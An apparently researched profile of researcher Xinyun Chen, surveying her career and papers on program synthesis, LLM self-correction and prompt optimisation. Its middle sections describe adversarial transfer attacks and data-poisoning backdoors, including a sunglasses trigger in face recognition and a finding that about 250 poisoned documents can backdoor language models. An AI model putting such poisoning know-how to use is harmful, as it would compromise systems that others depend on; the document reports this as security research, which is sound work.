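# Xinyun Chen: her career and research, from Berkeley to Google DeepMind and Meta

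## Education, positions and main collaborators

Xinyun Chen is a research scientist at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the AI organisation that Meta set up in mid-2025. She was previously a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind, and before that a doctoral student of Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley. Most of her recent research concerns large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text, including computer code. She has studied how well they reason, how they write programs, and whether they can correct their own mistakes.

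Chen came to these models from two older fields, program synthesis and adversarial machine learning, and was already publishing in both as an undergraduate. Program synthesis means producing a program automatically from a description, from examples of inputs and outputs, or from surrounding context, as when a spreadsheet proposes a formula for an empty cell. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can attack learned models and how to defend them.

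### Education

In 2012 Chen won gold in the China district of the Asia-Pacific Informatics Olympiad, a programming contest for school pupils, and silver in the contest that China uses to pick its national team. From September 2013 to June 2017 she studied at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in the ACM Honored Class, a selective computer science programme, where she ranked first of 30. The university gave her bachelor's thesis a prize reserved for the top 1%.

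Chen's passion for deep learning began during a research stay at the National Institute of Informatics in Japan, where she designed and built an object detection system for drones, according to Meta Research's *Facebook Fellow Spotlight* (2021). The article gives no date for the stay, but she had a deep learning paper out by 2016, so it was probably in her first years at university.

Chen's connection with Berkeley also predates her doctorate. In the acknowledgements of her dissertation, *Learning-Based Program Synthesis* (2022), she recalls joining Song's laboratory as a visiting student in her third undergraduate year. Their first project was a neural network that turned a description in ordinary language into a single program statement. It led to a paper at NeurIPS 2016, one of the main machine learning conferences, with Chen as first author. In spring 2017, still before she enrolled,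 she and Song's group had a paper at ICLR, another of the main conferences, on attacks that carry over from one model to another.

She began her PhD in August 2017, with a fellowship from Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences, and finished in May 2022. Song chaired her dissertation committee, which also included Alvin Cheung and Bruno Olshausen. In 2021 Chen worked as a graduate student instructor on two Berkeley courses, an introduction to AI and a course on deep reinforcement learning.

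The dissertation covers only part of Chen's research from those years. Its chapters deal with program synthesis and with models that reason by writing programs. They leave out her work on attacks, although eight of the 18 papers she wrote with Song are about attacking or defending machine learning systems.

### Internships and awards

By her third year Chen had interned at Facebook AI Research and Google Brain, according to Meta Research's 2020 profile *Xinyun Chen*. Yuandong Tian hosted her at Facebook and Denny Zhou at Google Brain, then one of two large AI labs under Google's parent company, alongside DeepMind. She had met both men as a senior undergraduate. Chen wrote that they kept talking with her regularly after the internships ended and that their mentorship played a key role in her doctoral life.

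Petros Maniatis, Rishabh Singh and Charles Sutton of Google Brain's program synthesis team also mentored her. With them and others, she built SpreadsheetCoder, a model that predicts spreadsheet formulas. Google used the model in Google Sheets.

While a student at Berkeley, Chen also became an author of AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for competitive programming, through an internship. The work appeared in *Science* in 2022. In her dissertation she thanks Yujia Li for introducing her to the AlphaCode team and bringing her into the project "in my internship". She does not name the company. It was probably DeepMind, but an intern at Google Brain could perhaps have joined the project as well, so there is not enough evidence to list DeepMind among her employers at that date. Chen, a former contest medallist, wrote that she had dreamed of an agent able to beat human programmers at competitive programming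 ever since she started in program synthesis.

Facebook (now Meta) awarded Chen one of its fellowships for doctoral students in 2020. The fellowship paid tuition for up to two years, and Meta Research describes fellows as working at their own universities, independently of the company. Through the fellowship and the internship, Chen had dealings with the company years before she took a job there.

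She was also named a Rising Star in EECS, a distinction for young researchers in electrical engineering and computer science, in both 2020 and 2021. In her 2021 research summary, on MIT's *Xinyun Chen* page, she granted that language models trained on a great deal of code could sometimes write moderately complicated programs, but argued that scale alone did not give a model complex reasoning beyond matching text patterns. Her solution at the time was to attach a symbolic module to the neural network, so that the system would write a small program for the task and run it. Within two years she was working mainly on the large models themselves.

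### Google

Chen's exact start date at Google does not appear to be public, but the most likely year is 2022. She finished at Berkeley that May, and from 2023 she published much more often with Zhou and other Google researchers. The papers alone are weak evidence, since she had also published with Zhou as a student.

If 2022 is right, she joined before Google Brain merged with DeepMind in 2023 to form Google DeepMind (The Next Web, *Barret Zoph is going back to Google*), so accounts of her career may place her at Google Brain, Google or Google DeepMind without contradicting one another.

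She rose to staff research scientist, a senior grade, and worked on reasoning and "deep research" for Gemini, Google's family of large language models. In deep research, a model searches many sources and writes up what it finds.

Her talks roughly track how her interests changed. Nearly all of her invited talks from 2018 to 2022 were about program synthesis or reasoning with programs. Between November 2023 and June 2024 she gave five talks titled "Self-Improvement with Large Language Models". Adversarial machine learning took up less of her research after her doctorate, but she stayed active in the field by organising workshops. She co-chaired AISec, a workshop on AI and security, from 2022 to 2024, and helped run workshops on adversarial machine learning at the computer vision conference CVPR in most years from 2020 to 2024.

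Chen co-organised a workshop on LLM agents at ICLR in 2024. An LLM agent is a system in which a language model plans and takes actions, such as running code or using tools, over several steps. She also helped teach two courses on agents at Berkeley in 2024 and 2025, while she was at Google.

### The move to Meta

By May 2026 Chen had left Google DeepMind for Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on reasoning in language models, code generation and AI safety. The date of the move is not public, but the group was new in the summer of 2025. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, named Shengjia Zhao, formerly of OpenAI, as its chief scientist that July, and more than a dozen former OpenAI employees had joined in the previous two months, according to Fortune (2025). Chen therefore joined the group in the ten months or so between its founding and May 2026, though she may have worked elsewhere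 in Meta first.

Google Research's staff page, *Xinyun Chen*, still listed her in September 2025, but it is poor evidence of where she was working that autumn and so doesn't shorten that window. Nobody seems to have kept the page up to date. It gives the research interests of her student years, doesn't mention language models, and lists two papers, both from 2021. Course pages that introduce her as a Google researcher are also weak evidence, because they were correct when written but may not have been updated since.

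More than one researcher appears to share her name, which also causes confusion. The entry *Xinyun Chen* in the online directory LLMpeople describes a researcher at FAIR, Meta's fundamental research laboratory, and credits this person with reports on Google's Gemini and PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 3. Its "official" homepage link leads to someone else's site. The entry seems to combine two people's careers, so neither its account of her employer nor its list of reports is reliable.

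### Main collaborators

Chen had published about sixty papers by early 2025, many of them with a small group of collaborators. The table shows how many she had written with six of these collaborators by then. Two papers from 2020 have both Song and Zhou as authors, so they count in both rows.

| Collaborator | Joint papers | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Denny Zhou | 23 | Reasoning in language models; before that, spreadsheet formulas and neural-symbolic models |
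| Dawn Song | 18 | Program synthesis; attacks and defences |
| Chang Liu | 7 | Program synthesis; attacks |
| Bo Li | 7 | Attacks, defences and the security of training data |
| Yuandong Tian | 7 | Code optimisation, decompiling and program synthesis |
| Xuezhi Wang | 6 | Prompting and reasoning in language models |

Song, a Berkeley professor who specializes in AI security, was Chen's most consistent collaborator early in her career. Their joint papers all date from 2016 to 2022. Chang Liu, a member of Song's group, co-wrote many of them. Song also co-wrote every paper that Liu and Chen worked on together, and three of the program synthesis papers from 2018 and 2019 are by Chen, Liu and Song alone.

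Bo Li, who also spent time in Song's group, worked with Chen mostly on security. They wrote a workshop paper in 2016 on retraining classifiers to withstand attacks, and Li later co-authored Chen's best-known attack paper, on planting hidden behaviour in a model through its training data. They also contributed to a survey of such attacks, and later to a study of how far language models memorise logic puzzles.

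In 2019, Chen and Tian, her host at Facebook, wrote a paper on solving optimisation problems by rewriting a solution piece by piece. She also worked with Tian and Song on one of her last doctoral papers on program synthesis.

Chen collaborated more with Zhou as she worked less with Song. Five of her papers with Zhou appeared between 2020 and 2022, and the other 18 came later, when she was at Google. Zhou founded Google Brain's reasoning team, whose methods include chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Chen also worked with Xuezhi Wang in this later period. Zhou co-wrote all six of their papers, including one on using language models as optimisers and one on choosing the best of several answers from the same model.

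The list of six leaves out at least one regular collaboration. Between 2021 and 2023, Yujian Gan and Matthew Purver wrote five papers with Chen, without Song or Zhou, on turning questions in ordinary language into database queries.

Three of the six collaborators have since gone to Meta as well. Chen was already there when Song and Li joined Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2026, together with Sanmi Koyejo. Song, Li and Koyejo had co-founded Virtue AI, a start-up that sells security tools for AI systems. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* reported their hiring, citing an internal post. Song and Li report to Nat Friedman, an executive in the group. Song is vice-president of AI research and is expected to help shape Meta's safety and security work, according to Chow (2026), in *Meta’s new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*.

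The evidence on Zhou is weaker. Shopifreaks' *Google DeepMind has lost six researchers to Meta, OpenAI, and Anthropic* (2026), a short item in an e-commerce newsletter, reports that he left Google DeepMind for Meta around February 2026 without an announcement. Outsiders reportedly noticed only because his LinkedIn job title had changed. The item also counts Song among the researchers DeepMind lost, although she came to Meta from Berkeley and Virtue AI. The report about Zhou may well be right, but confirmation from Zhou or Meta would be better.

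Nothing public shows that Chen, her adviser and her mentor planned to work together again at Meta. Moves from DeepMind to Meta were common at the time. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 21% went to Meta, according to Zeki figures published by Fortune (2026). Only Anthropic took more, with 25%. At that rate, anyone who had written papers with dozens of DeepMind colleagues and then moved to Meta could expect to meet a few of them there by chance. Former colleagues do recruit one another, and that may have happened here, but without a date for Chen's move, it is unclear whether she or Zhou went first.

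## Doctoral research on attacks and on program synthesis

Until 2022, Chen worked on adversarial machine learning and program synthesis in parallel. Her main attack papers date from 2016 and 2017, and her main synthesis papers date from 2019 to 2022.

### Attacks that carry over between models

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. To make one from a photograph, an attacker usually calculates how each pixel affects the model's answer, then changes the pixels in the way that most increases the model's error. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders. An attacker can instead make the image using a model that anybody can download and hope that the company's model makes the same mistake. Researchers call this transfer, and before Chen's work they had studied it mostly on small sets of simple images, such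 as handwritten digits.

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues tested, on a larger scale than earlier work, whether images altered to fool one neural network also fool others. They used five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. They altered the photographs to make one network misclassify them, tested the altered photographs on the other four, and repeated this for each network.

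Transfer was easy when any wrong answer counted. The other networks misclassified between 61% and 95% of the altered photographs, depending on the pair of networks. Making a second network give one particular wrong answer, such as "sea lion" for a pug, was much harder and worked at most 4% of the time for every pair.

Liu and colleagues then altered each photograph against four networks at once, guessing that an image that fools four models will probably fool a fifth. The fifth network now gave the chosen wrong label in 11% to 46% of cases. When any wrong label counted as a success, the fifth network got no more than 6% of the photographs right.

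On a scale from 0 to 255, these alterations changed the typical pixel by about 17 to 23 when any wrong answer would do, and by about 30 in the four-network attacks with a chosen label. Changes of less than 2 could fool the network they were made for but did not transfer well to others, so an attacker without access to the model had to make more visible changes.

Liu and colleagues offered a partial explanation for why attacks transfer. They drew maps on which each point is an altered version of a photograph, with the original in the middle. Around the original is a region where a network still gives the right label, and this region had nearly the same outline for all five networks. A change large enough to leave one network's region therefore usually left the others too, even though the most harmful directions of pixel change for different networks were almost at right angles to one another.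 Further out, the networks disagreed about which wrong label to give, which may be why a chosen label seldom transferred. The maps are limited evidence, because a flat map shows only a very thin slice of all the possible changes.

They also sent altered photographs to Clarifai.com, a commercial image classification service, without knowing its model, training data or list of labels. Of the images they had altered, using four networks, to receive a chosen label, 76% received labels unrelated to the photograph, and 18% received labels close to the chosen one. When they altered a picture of a rose hip to be labelled "stupa", a Buddhist monument, Clarifai returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". The researchers judged the labels by eye, so both figures are rough, but keeping the model secret had clearly not protected it. Research on the subject continues, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability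 on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, cites the paper along with nearly a decade of later attacks.

Combining models had helped attackers, but He, Wei and colleagues (2017), including Chen, found in *Adversarial Example Defenses* that combining defences did not help defenders enough. They examined two defences whose parts were designed to work together and a third that combined three independent methods. An attacker who adapted to each defence could beat all three with only small changes to the image.

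### Planting a backdoor through training data

An attacker can also tamper with a model's training data to change what the model learns, which is called data poisoning. Chen's best-known attack paper uses data poisoning to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues used the example of a face recognition system that controls entry to a building. The attacker wants the system to mistake anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses for an employee with access.

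This attacker does not know the model's design or any of the genuine training images, and cannot touch the training process. They can only add a small number of falsely labelled images to the training set, as a dishonest member of a data collection team could. The model must also keep working normally for everyone else, or its owners might notice. In most earlier poisoning research, the goal was to make a model worse overall, and poisoned data often made up a large part of the training set.

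The experiments used around 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people. The researchers needed only five poisoned images to make the system mistake one particular face for somebody else's, and the attack worked in all ten trials. A trigger that anyone could wear, a pair of purple sunglasses, required more images. Chen and colleagues made the glasses faint in the poisoned images so that a person checking the data would probably miss them. With 57 such images, the sunglasses worked as a trigger more than 90% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed between 97.5% and 98%, about the same as for a clean model.

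The paper's summary reports a success rate above 90% with around 50 images, but the rate depended heavily on the trigger. With 57 images, a pair of large black-framed glasses worked only 7.25% of the time. Every pair exceeded 90% once the researchers added 577 images.

The 57 false images were only about one in 10,000 of the dataset's 600,000. But the dataset averaged about 470 pictures per person, so they would have made up roughly a tenth of the pictures under the targeted employee's name. They also showed other people's faces, so anyone who looked through that employee's pictures would have had a good chance of noticing them, though in a large dataset perhaps nobody would look.

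Chen and colleagues also tested the attack with real glasses, photographing five friends from five angles. With sunglasses, the attack worked in every photograph for two of the friends after 40 poisoned images, but for the other three its success rate stayed below 100% even after 200. Reading glasses were a weaker trigger than sunglasses.

The simple defences they tried failed. In one, they deleted the 5% of training images that differed most from the average, but this removed none of the poisoned images. They described the work as the first to show that backdoor poisoning was feasible under such weak assumptions. Other researchers had recently published similar "Trojan" attacks, but in those the attacker knew and controlled the model.

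Chen later contributed to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), a survey that sorts the known attacks on training data and the defences against them into a single scheme and lists open problems. Its premise is that organisations need so much data that they automate or outsource the collection, so no trustworthy person oversees what goes in.

That concern applies even more to LLMs, which learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. An attacker therefore didn't need to poison a fixed share of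 the text, which would have made larger models harder to attack. The backdoor in their main experiment only made the model produce gibberish when the prompt contained the trigger, and it is less clear whether so few documents could plant more complicated behaviour in a much larger model. But the 2017 finding that a handful of bad examples can matter in a very large dataset has held up well.

### Running a program while writing it

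Much of Chen's work on program synthesis uses execution feedback, which is information from running a program, such as its output or an error, that helps a system improve the program. Her clearest early example uses Karel, a teaching language from the 1980s. A Karel program steers a robot that can pick up and put down markers on a grid. The synthesis system receives five pairs of grids, each showing the world before and after an unknown program ran. It must write a program that turns every "before" into its "after". A sixth pair, which the system does not receive, tests whether the program works.

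Earlier neural systems wrote the whole program from these pairs before running any of it. In *Execution-Guided Neural Program Synthesis*, Chen, Liu and Song (2019) argued that this wasted information, because the first part of a program can usually run on its own. Their system writes one statement, runs it on all the examples, and replaces each "before" grid with the result. This leaves a new problem of the same kind, which is usually easier.

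Suppose the robot stands on the first of three squares in a row, facing the other two. In the target grid, it stands on the third square and a marker is on the second.

| Step | Current state | Statement the model writes | State after running it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot on square 1, no marker | `move()` | Robot on square 2, no marker |
| 2 | Robot on square 2, no marker | `putMarker()` | Robot on square 2, marker on square 2 |
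| 3 | Robot on square 2, marker on square 2 | `move()` | Robot on square 3, marker on square 2 |

An older kind of system would have to infer the robot's position by step 2 from its own unfinished program text, whereas this model can read it directly from the grid. After step 3, the current state matches the target, so the model ends the program.

Conditions and loops are harder, because a statement inside an "if" should not run on every example. The system therefore writes the condition first, checks which examples meet it, and then writes each branch using only the examples that would reach that branch. It handles a loop in much the same way, writing the body from the examples that would enter it. Amit Zohar and Lior Wolf had also used intermediate states in 2018, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, but for a language without loops or conditions.

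To train the model, the researchers ran the correct programs in a set of more than 1.1 million and recorded their intermediate states. They tested the model on 2,500 others. The table shows how often the model's program was right on all six pairs. The earlier method comes from Rudy Bunel and colleagues (2018). Reinforcement learning here means rewarding the model for any program that gives the right outputs.

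| Method | One model | Group of 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 71.91% | 78.80% |
| Earlier method with reinforcement learning | 77.12% | 84.84% |
| Execution-guided | 85.08% | 91.60% |
| Execution-guided with reinforcement learning | 86.04% | 92.00% |

The paper's main comparison is between 92% for a group of 15 models and 77% for a single model. With the same number of models on each side, running the program while it was being written added about nine percentage points for a single model and seven for a group. The groups also use execution to choose a program. Each of the 15 models writes one, and the system runs them all, discards any that fail the five given examples, and picks either the shortest or the most common of the rest.

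The system reproduced the original program exactly about 40% of the time, with or without execution guidance. Exact reproduction matters less, since many different programs can do the same job.

Karel is a small language and the test programs were random, so these scores are a poor guide to ordinary programming. The method also requires running unfinished programs, which C doesn't allow because a program has to compile first. Chen therefore worked with Song and Tian to train a network that estimates what an unfinished C program would have done so far. The system solved 55.2% of a set of short C problems, around 20 percentage points more than earlier methods without this network.

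Chen also co-wrote *Synthesize, Execute and Debug* (Gupta, Christensen and colleagues, 2020), which describes a system that writes a program, runs it and uses the results to repair it. She later applied the same idea to LLMs, calling it self-debugging.

### SpreadsheetCoder and AlphaCode

Few spreadsheet users would want to supply five worked examples for every formula, so in *SpreadsheetCoder*, Chen, Maniatis and colleagues (2021) tried to predict the formula for an empty cell from what was already in the sheet, with no instructions. For example, if the cell is at the bottom of a column of numbers headed "Score", in a row labelled "Total", the user probably wants the sum. The model receives the column headers and the contents of cells up to ten rows and ten columns away. It first predicts an outline of the formula, such as a sum over some range, and then predicts which cells are in the range.

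The researchers trained SpreadsheetCoder on 770,000 formulas from sheets shared within Google. Its first suggestion matched the user's own formula 42.51% of the time, and its first ten suggestions included that formula 58.57% of the time. RobustFill, an earlier neural system that they retrained on the same data, was right on its first suggestion 31.14% of the time. Without the table headers, SpreadsheetCoder's accuracy fell to 20.47%. A model given no data from the sheet reached 10.56%, so the other cells added about ten percentage points and the headers added another 22.

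It is hard to tell from these figures how useful the model was in practice. Chen and colleagues counted a suggestion as right only if it was identical to the user's formula, so they marked some correct formulas as wrong. On the other hand, they left out formulas that referred to other tabs or to distant cells, and most of the rest were short. The model also made mistakes that a careless user might not catch. In one example, it added up a column that already contained a subtotal, counting some numbers twice. On spreadsheets from the energy company Enron, its accuracy was only 29.8%, mainly because the software often failed to recognise the headers.

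Google nevertheless put the model into Google Sheets to suggest formulas. Few doctoral projects become part of a product with so many users. Singh and Lin (2021) presented the work to the public that October in *Predicting Spreadsheet Formulas from Semi-structured Contexts*. According to the paper, SpreadsheetCoder helped 82% more users to write formulas than the rule-based system in Google Sheets. This figure is relative, so it doesn't show how many people accepted a suggestion.

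AlphaCode was built for a much harder problem, competitive programming, in which contestants read a long description in ordinary language, devise an algorithm and write the code. DeepMind estimated that AlphaCode ranked within the top 54% of contestants, slightly below the middle. That was impressive for 2022, though later models have far surpassed it.

Chen is one of the paper's 26 authors but is not among the 13 joint first authors. She joined the team as an intern at DeepMind, according to a biography that Princeton University (2022) published for one of her talks.

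### What the dissertation says unites this work

In her 2022 dissertation, Chen argues that a model should use both a program's structure and what the program does when it runs, instead of treating the program as just another string of text. She argues that such a model will write longer and more complicated programs correctly. The work on Karel and C uses what programs do when they run. Other chapters rely more on structure. In one, a model translates between programming languages by converting one tree of nested parts into another.

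The last part of the dissertation covers Chen's systems that reason by writing and running small programs. She wanted them to handle questions slightly different from those in training, which ordinary networks often got wrong. She tested one on SCAN, a benchmark in which a model turns commands such as "jump around right thrice" into sequences of actions. When the test commands needed longer sequences than those in training, her system got all of them right. The best ordinary network without extra training data got about 20% right. One rival system also reached 100%, but its designers had built in considerable knowledge of the form of the rules.

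The result is striking, but SCAN is an artificial task with a few simple rules, so the result did not show that larger networks would need the same help with ordinary language. In the introduction, Chen made a broader claim, that numerical reasoning over text was "not naturally achievable even with massive pre-training". That judgement now looks mistaken, since large models can do much of this reasoning by writing out their steps.

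The conclusion also connects program synthesis to her research on attacks. When a model answers with a program, people can read the program to check how the model reached its result. Chen suggested that such models might also be more robust when their inputs differ from the training data, and left the question for future work.

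## Research at Google on reasoning and code in language models

At Google, Chen repeatedly studied whether large language models can improve their own answers. Two of her 2023 papers, both of which appeared at ICLR 2024, report results that seem to conflict. Models fixed their own programs in one paper, but in the other they mostly made their reasoning worse when they reviewed it. Today's models are much stronger than the ones in these papers, so the scores are out of date, but researchers are still working out when a model can usefully check itself.

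### Self-debugging

Chen is the first of four authors on *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023). In the paper, a model writes a program and then explains it in ordinary language. It then gets feedback on whether the program is right, either from running the program on tests or from its own comparison of the explanation with the task. If the feedback is negative, the model tries again, up to ten times, though most successful runs ended within three rounds. The researchers only put a few worked examples of debugging in the prompt, without retraining the models.

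One of their examples concerns a shop's database. The question is which customers have both "On Road" and "Shipped" as an order status.

1. The first query finds customers with an order marked "On Road" or "Shipped". The explanation spells out the "or", which does not match the "both" in the question.
2. The second query looks for a single order with both statuses. No order can have two, so the database returns an empty table.
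3. The third query finds the two groups of customers separately and keeps the names that appear in both, which is correct.

The researchers tested four models on three benchmarks. The models had to write database queries for Spider, translate C++ into Python for TransCoder, and write short Python programs that match a description for MBPP. The table gives the percentage of problems solved before and after self-debugging, using the best form of feedback for each model.

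| Model | Spider | TransCoder | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 81.3 → 84.1 | 80.4 → 92.5 | 61.4 → 70.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.1 → 72.2 | 89.1 → 92.7 | 67.6 → 74.2 |
| GPT-4 | 73.2 → 73.6 | 77.3 → 90.4 | 72.8 → 80.6 |
| StarCoder | 64.7 → 64.9 | 70.0 → 76.6 | 47.2 → 53.2 |

Spider has no tests, and only Codex, an OpenAI code model, gained much on it. Codex gained nine points on the hardest problems.

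The TransCoder gains are large partly because the prompt included all ten tests for each problem and the model started debugging only if its program failed one. It could therefore never break a correct program. MBPP is a stricter benchmark, because the model saw one test and the researchers kept two hidden.

### Reviewing an answer without outside help

Chen is second of the seven authors on the other paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), and shares equal credit with the first, Jie Huang. The paper studied intrinsic self-correction, its term for a model revising its own answer with no outside information about whether the answer was right. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again.

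The experiments used school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA). The table gives the percentage of correct answers before review and after two rounds of review.

| Model | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 → 74.7 | 75.8 → 41.8 | 26.0 → 25.0 |
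| GPT-4 | 95.5 → 89.0 | 82.0 → 80.0 | 49.0 → 43.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 → 90.0 | 84.0 → 83.0 | Not tested |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 62.0 → 36.5 | 64.0 → 36.5 | Not tested |

Every score fell, but some fell only slightly. Models other than GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per benchmark, or 100 for HotpotQA, so GPT-4-Turbo's score dropped by just three questions on one benchmark and two on another. With a differently worded request for a review, its GSM8K score dropped by one question. The results are good evidence that reviewing did not help these models, but weaker evidence that it harmed the best of them.

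In one example, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that he spends $2.50 a day, or $75 over 30 days. When the researchers prompted it to find problems with this answer, it calculated that four yogurts last two days, so Terry needs 15 sets of four. It then multiplied the daily cost by 15 and changed its answer to $37.50.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right one wrong than to correct a wrong one. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options often look plausible, and asking the model to find problems with its answer may push it towards one of those options.

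Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, and the paper gives three reasons for them. One is that some researchers had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. But each question has five options, so guessing twice among the other four whenever the first answer was wrong would have raised the score to about 88%. GPT-4's score rose only to 85.5%, which is lower than guessing would have achieved.

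Other studies had several copies of a model debate an answer, but did not compare this fairly with self-consistency, a simpler method that takes the most common of several independent answers. With nine responses per question for each method, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and self-consistency scored 88.2%.

The last reason was poor first prompts. In one task, the model had to write text using 20 to 30 given words, but only the request for a revision made clear that it had to use all of them. When Huang and colleagues put this requirement in the first prompt, the model used 81.8% of the words on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%.

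### Does outside feedback explain the difference?

Huang and colleagues suggested a way to reconcile the two papers. They cited self-debugging as a case where a model has outside help, since running a program reveals errors that the model would miss. Chen had already used this kind of execution feedback in her doctoral work.

Chen and colleagues tested this explanation directly in the self-debugging paper by repeating two of the experiments without running any code. The table shows the gain in percentage points, again using the best form of feedback.

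| Model | TransCoder, with and without running code | MBPP, with and without running code |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 12.1 and 3.5 | 9.4 and 4.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.6 and 0.0 | 6.6 and 1.6 |
| GPT-4 | 13.1 and 1.1 | 7.8 and 3.6 |

Outside feedback therefore accounts for most of the gain on TransCoder, but only about half of the gain on MBPP for Codex and GPT-4. Choosing the best form of feedback slightly overstates the gains, and one form made Codex worse on MBPP when it could not run code. Even so, GPT-4 improved on MBPP with every form, so the models could sometimes correct code without outside feedback.

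The remaining gain may come from the task, since an MBPP prompt includes a sample test that a model can work through even if it cannot run the program. The yogurt problem includes no comparable check. The worked examples of debugging may also have helped, at least for Codex. A reliable way to tell a right answer from a wrong one seems to matter most, and running code is an especially good one. This is compatible with the conclusion of Huang and colleagues, who limited it to reasoning and noted that models can judge some other things well, such as whether a reply is inappropriate.

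### Models that check themselves

If poor judgement is the problem, training might fix it. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this, without Chen, in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They rewarded a model for correct answers, with a bonus for changing a wrong first answer to a right second one and a penalty for the reverse. The training used known answers, which the model did not have during the final test.

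Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when the model reviewed its work. After training, review raised the score from 60.0% to 64.4%, mostly because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems on which it did so fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share it corrected rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. This fits the diagnosis of Huang and colleagues well.

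Chen returned to the subject in *SETS* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by Jiefeng Chen on which she was the third of seven authors. It presents an inference-time technique, which improves a trained model's answers by changing how the model is used, without retraining it. The model writes many answers to a question, checks each one, and revises any that fail its check. The technique then selects the most common final answer. SETS improved accuracy by up to 10.9% on planning, reasoning, mathematics and coding tasks. The researchers compared it with other methods using similar amounts of computation, as Huang and colleagues had urged.

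They also measured self-correction alone, using four models on six benchmarks. After two rounds, accuracy had risen in 19 of the 24 cases, stayed the same in three and fallen in two. These results were much better than those from 2023, but they varied by task. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 77.1% to 90.1% on trip planning, where 97% of the answers it marked as wrong were in fact wrong. On a set of MATH problems, that figure was only 15%, and its score fell from 94.8% to 93.0%. A trip plan has stated constraints that a model can check one at a time, which may be why its checks were much more accurate on that task.

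Even with SETS, a model without built-in reasoning could not match a "thinking" model, one that reasons at length before it answers, when both generated the same amount of text. This was true even when the thinking model did not use SETS.

Studies from 2026 suggest that such reasoning models correct themselves mainly while they are working. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* found that they regularly questioned a step before any obvious error had appeared, which ordinary models rarely did. But asking them to check their work afterwards may not help much. In *FoE*, 67% of reasoning models' responses to errors within their first solution were real corrections. In later solutions, the models mostly either left the error in place or only appeared to fix it.

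Some reported gains are also illusory. According to *The Calibration Floor* (2026), a second attempt often just puts the answer in a form the marking software can read. Separating this effect from real changes removed most of the large apparent gains, mainly in models with up to 12 billion parameters.

Results are better for agents that can run their own checks. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents that work through a computer's command line. When the agents' checks reported an error, they were right 93% of the time, but they caught only 61% of the wrong solutions. Accuracy rose by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete attempt and the final one. These results support self-debugging, although an agent's belief that its solution is correct remains weak evidence that it is.

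### Language models as optimisers

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), a third paper from ICLR 2024, avoids the problem of self-judgement by giving the model a score for everything it proposes. Yang, Wang and colleagues called the method OPRO, for "Optimization by PROmpting", and used it mainly to find better prompts. Chen is the last of the paper's seven authors and shares equal credit with the first, Chengrun Yang.

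One model receives the 20 best instructions so far, with their scores and a few sample problems, and writes eight new instructions. A second model tries each new instruction on a small set of training problems, about 260 for GSM8K, and the percentage it gets right becomes the instruction's score. The best 20 instructions go into the next round.

The best-known result is the instruction "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." With it, Google's PaLM 2-L solved 80.2% of the GSM8K test problems, compared with 71.8% with "Let's think step by step", which human researchers had devised, and 34.0% with no instruction. On Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, OPRO's instructions beat "Let's think step by step" by more than five points on 19 tasks, and the paper reports gains of up to 50% over prompts written by people.

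The famous phrase's success was probably specific to one model, a version of PaLM 2-L that had not been trained to follow instructions. For text-bison, which had, the best GSM8K instruction was different and beat the best human prompt by only about three points. Small changes in wording also had odd effects. With PaLM 2-L, "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5%, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored only 49.4%. This sensitivity is a good reason to search for prompts automatically, but also a reason not to expect the best prompts to work elsewhere. OPRO's GSM8K instructions did, however, carry over to two other sets of mathematics problems.

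Yang and colleagues also used OPRO to look for the shortest route through a set of points. With ten points, all three models tested found the shortest route every time. With 50, GPT-4's routes were on average 11% longer than the shortest, slightly worse than those from a simple standard method, and text-bison's were more than three times as long as the shortest. The researchers did not expect OPRO to beat specialised software.

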